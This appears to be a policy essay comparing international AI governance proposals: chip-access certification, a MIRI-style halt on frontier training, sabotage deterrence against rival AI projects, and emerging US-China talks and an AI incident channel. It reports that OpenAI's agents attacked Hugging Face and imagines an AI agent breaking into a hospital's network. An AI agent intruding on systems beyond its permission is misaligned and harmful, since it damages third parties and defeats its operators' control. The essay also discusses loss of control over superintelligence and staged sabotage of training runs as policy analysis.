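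A state that failed certification would lose access to chips, but could regain it by fixing its rules. O'Sullivan wanted similar penalties for rogue states, tied to behaviour that a government can change. The penalty also falls on the home state for failing to supervise its developers, so foreign governments don't have to deal with the companies directly.

The plan is weakest against the United States, which matters most because it is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agreement could put pressure on the United Arab Emirates to regulate a data centre, but it could not put the same pressure on the United States. In September 2024, Belfield treated the American rule on reporting large training runs as an early step towards certification. President Trump has since revoked the rule, so the United States might not meet Belfield's standard for importing chips, but no other country is likely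 to refuse to supply it. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could try together, since they make the chips or the equipment used to produce them, but all four rely on American military protection or trade.

Belfield expected China to stay outside at first. China objects to American chip controls, and the United States and its allies fear that Chinese inspectors would be spies. He argued that his agreement would offer China a way to earn access to advanced chips, which the 2024 controls did not. It is now less clear how much China would give for that access. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, as China tries to build its own chip industry. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. If so, the offer would still be worth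 something to Beijing, but its value will fall as Chinese chips improve.

### A halt led by the United States and China

Belfield wants to license frontier training, whereas Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training until development could continue without catastrophic risk. People could keep using safe current AI applications.

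As early as 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* contained a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles taken from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

The MIRI agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. For example, if a large model could be trained across many small, scattered data centres, inspectors could no longer look for one enormous building. Belfield concedes that such training methods, or big improvements in efficiency, would undermine his plan too. But a ban on research is much harder to check than a limit on training. A scientist can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, although testing it on a large model still takes a lot of chips.

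To carry out such an agreement, Congress would have to outlaw ordinary research at American companies, and no existing law clearly lets a president stop even a single training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. One attraction for companies is that the halt would apply to all of them, so a developer that says it races only because its rivals do would no longer have that reason. Nobody would have to decide which developers are rogues either, because the agreement would stop a careful company's next model along with a careless one's.

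Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of moratoriums. They argue that armed forces want the very abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause, and that each side would carry on in secret because it expected the other to. MIRI emphasises verification in response to the fear of secret work, but verification does not remove the military's interest in cheating. The agreement would therefore depend on inspectors being able to catch a government determined to hide its work. Hendrycks and colleagues add that states break treaties that are not backed by a threat of force, and their own proposal relies on such a threat.

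### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. They expect that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that knew this would not start one.

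The sabotage could escalate through several stages:

1. Spies read the developer's internal messages and learn what it is building.
2. Hackers or bribed employees secretly spoil the training, so that the model turns out badly. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or its power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre or its power plant.
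5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defending against all this is impractical. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave it vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They want governments to preserve this vulnerability, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they restricted missile defences in 1972. They also want governments to build large data centres far from cities and tell each other in advance what would provoke each stage.

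The threat of sabotage could lead to inspections. A government that fears an attack has a reason to show its rivals that a data centre is only serving customers. The paper suggests that an AI system could examine a developer's code on the spot and report only whether it broke the rules, so that no foreign inspector would learn the developer's secrets.

The deterrence theory describes a contest between governments, but companies are building the leading American models. If China threatened OpenAI, deterrence would not be mutual, because OpenAI could not retaliate. China would have to threaten the US government, which could retaliate but might not know what OpenAI was training, since it has no general requirement that companies report large training runs or internal models. A Chinese intelligence service that had hacked OpenAI's messages could know more about a project than the American officials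 who received the threat.

If the warning were specific and the officials believed it, the government could put enormous pressure on the company, and a president facing a foreign attack would probably stretch some emergency law to stop the training run. But he would need time to find out what was happening, and a rival that thought superintelligence was weeks away might not wait. Stopping the run would also mean publicly obeying a Chinese threat. Deterrence would work better if the government already had inspectors inside the company and clear authority to halt training, both of which advocates of domestic regulation want for other reasons.

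Another difficulty is that secret sabotage would delay a project without deterring anybody. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it because training runs often go wrong by themselves, so a spoiled one need not cause a diplomatic crisis. But a company that thinks its run failed because of a software bug will fix the bug and try again.

The word "rogue" could make attacks on data centres easier to justify. An attack on a data centre in Texas is an attack on American territory, whoever owns the building. If China described the owner as a rogue that Washington could not or would not control, it could present the attack as policing. Some governments already use this argument to justify strikes on armed groups in other countries. American officials could say the same about a Chinese developer whose agents kept breaking into American networks. The government under attack would probably reject the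 description in either case. The data centre might also be running software for hospitals, and if it were in Malaysia or the Emirates, a third country would suffer the damage.

Hendrycks and colleagues use "rogue actors" to mean terrorists and small pariah states, and do not apply the label in this way. Writers who call American developers rogue states to argue for stricter American law should consider who else could use the phrase.

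### Wright's objection about rational leaders

Deterrence by sabotage also depends on who makes the decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues write that it requires dangerous AI to stay in the hands of "rational actors", which they take to include the great powers. The journalist Robert Wright questions that kind of assumption in NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, written a few days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. His objection applies to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, although he does not discuss it.

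Wright imagines that a small group uses a model with its safeguards removed to shut down part of the American power grid. Commentators hostile to China blame Beijing on circumstantial evidence. An unwise president orders an attack on China's grid in return, China retaliates, and the exchange escalates to missiles. Wright thinks this is unlikely within a year or two, but thinks even a small chance of nuclear war justifies trying to reduce it. The Hugging Face attack made the scenario more plausible, because the company did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward.

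The Economist's Washington bureau chief replied that the United States was unlikely to blame China wrongly for such an attack, and that governments usually keep their retaliation limited. Wright answers that this presumes a president who appoints competent intelligence officials and listens to them. He calls this faith in sensible leaders "rational actorism". He cites a Wall Street Journal report in which a senior official described Trump as in "revenge mode" during eleven days of bombing Iran. He does not think the problem is limited to Trump. He writes that Americans tend to see Xi Jinping as free to pursue China's interests coolly, although Xi may sometimes have to satisfy nationalist feeling at home.

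Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would leave far more room for anger and bad advice than nuclear deterrence does. A defender of deterrence could reply that the peace between nuclear powers has mostly held, even though some of the people in charge of the weapons have been reckless. US Strategic Command even recommended in 1995 that the country seem a little irrational. But radar and satellites can usually show where a missile came from, and nobody mistakes a nuclear explosion for an accident. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, leaders would have to judge whether a failed cooling system was sabotage, who caused it, and how strong a response would end the matter.

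### The dispute over nuclear models

Belfield, MIRI and Hendrycks all borrow from nuclear policy. Critics have objected to such borrowing since 2023, when the UN Secretary-General and others called for an "IAEA for AI". Belfield answers three of their criticisms.

Governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA in 1957, but they do not agree about the danger of AI. Belfield thought in 2024 that the main states already accepted that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing would settle more of the question. Testing has since settled it for hacking, but not whether a superintelligence would escape human control, which is the danger MIRI cares about most.

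Critics also say that AI is intangible software. Belfield agrees that a finished model is intangible, but says that training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. He adds that the AI chip supply chain is easier to monitor than the nuclear one, because many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

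The last criticism is that the IAEA has failed anyway. Belfield replies that by most assessments it has been remarkably successful, and that about nine in ten members of the United Nations have joined. The agency's model agreement on inspections came only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding, and he expects an AI agency to grow just as gradually. That pace is a weak point in 2026, because a plan that takes ten years to reach its first inspections will not govern models that companies replace every few months.

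Other differences between AI and nuclear technology matter more to the design of a treaty. A bomb needs a roughly known quantity of plutonium, so nuclear inspectors can count the material. The nearest equivalent for AI is a limit on the computation used in training. Belfield expects governments to raise this limit over time so that it covers only a few of the largest models. But as methods improve, developers can produce the same dangerous ability with less computation, so a limit meant to track danger would have to fall.

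For an AI treaty, private ownership of the developers matters less than which countries would have to accept inspections. Governments own nuclear weapons, but private power companies own Japan's reactors, and the IAEA inspects them regularly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires inspections mainly in the others. An AI treaty would have to include inspections in the United States and China, the countries furthest ahead in AI.

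Arms control between Washington and Moscow is a better precedent, because the United States let its main rival monitor an American company. Under a 1987 treaty banning a class of missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored the gates of a privately owned rocket-motor plant in Utah for 13 years, while American inspectors did the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk.

Inspectors under a missile treaty could check anything large enough to hold a banned missile stage. The weights of a frontier model can be sent over a network, and a thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. This is the most serious difference between missiles and models. A treaty can limit the training of new models fairly well, but not the spread of existing ones. It would therefore have to apply before or during training and require governments to make developers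 guard their weights. When Belfield wrote, he believed that no company's security was likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign intelligence agency.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun with steps much smaller than a treaty. Their first high-level discussion of AI risk took place near San Francisco in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Even so, the two countries agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control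 of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Alarm over the model in Washington and Beijing led to quiet discussions before Trump visited China in May. In September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

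Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by November.

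In a speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said that the United States and China were setting up a direct line to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when they would be negotiated. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of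 AI.

Bessent described one result more precisely, saying the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, and they have yet to decide which operations are major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The promise is narrower than the limit on autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to give up in February, because a general could order an attack and still let machines choose each target.

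Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented American chips, and two Chinese ministries protested. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes agreement on limits harder. But he also thinks talking can help each side understand the risks.

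The incident channel affects companies more directly than anything else the two governments have announced. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, if it happened in China or the United States, would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

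Nuclear accidents provide a precedent. In 1986 the Soviet Union admitted to the Chernobyl disaster only after Sweden had detected the fallout. Within months, states adopted a convention that requires governments to warn other states of any accident whose radioactive release could cross a border and endanger them. The convention covers both state-owned and company-owned plants, and it works because reactor operators have to report accidents to their national regulator.

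Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents, and probably some technical staff to run the channel. In early December 2026, California had a reporting law with a narrow definition of an incident, and several federal bills had not passed. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, American officials might have nothing to tell Beijing until OpenAI noticed the intrusion and chose to report it.
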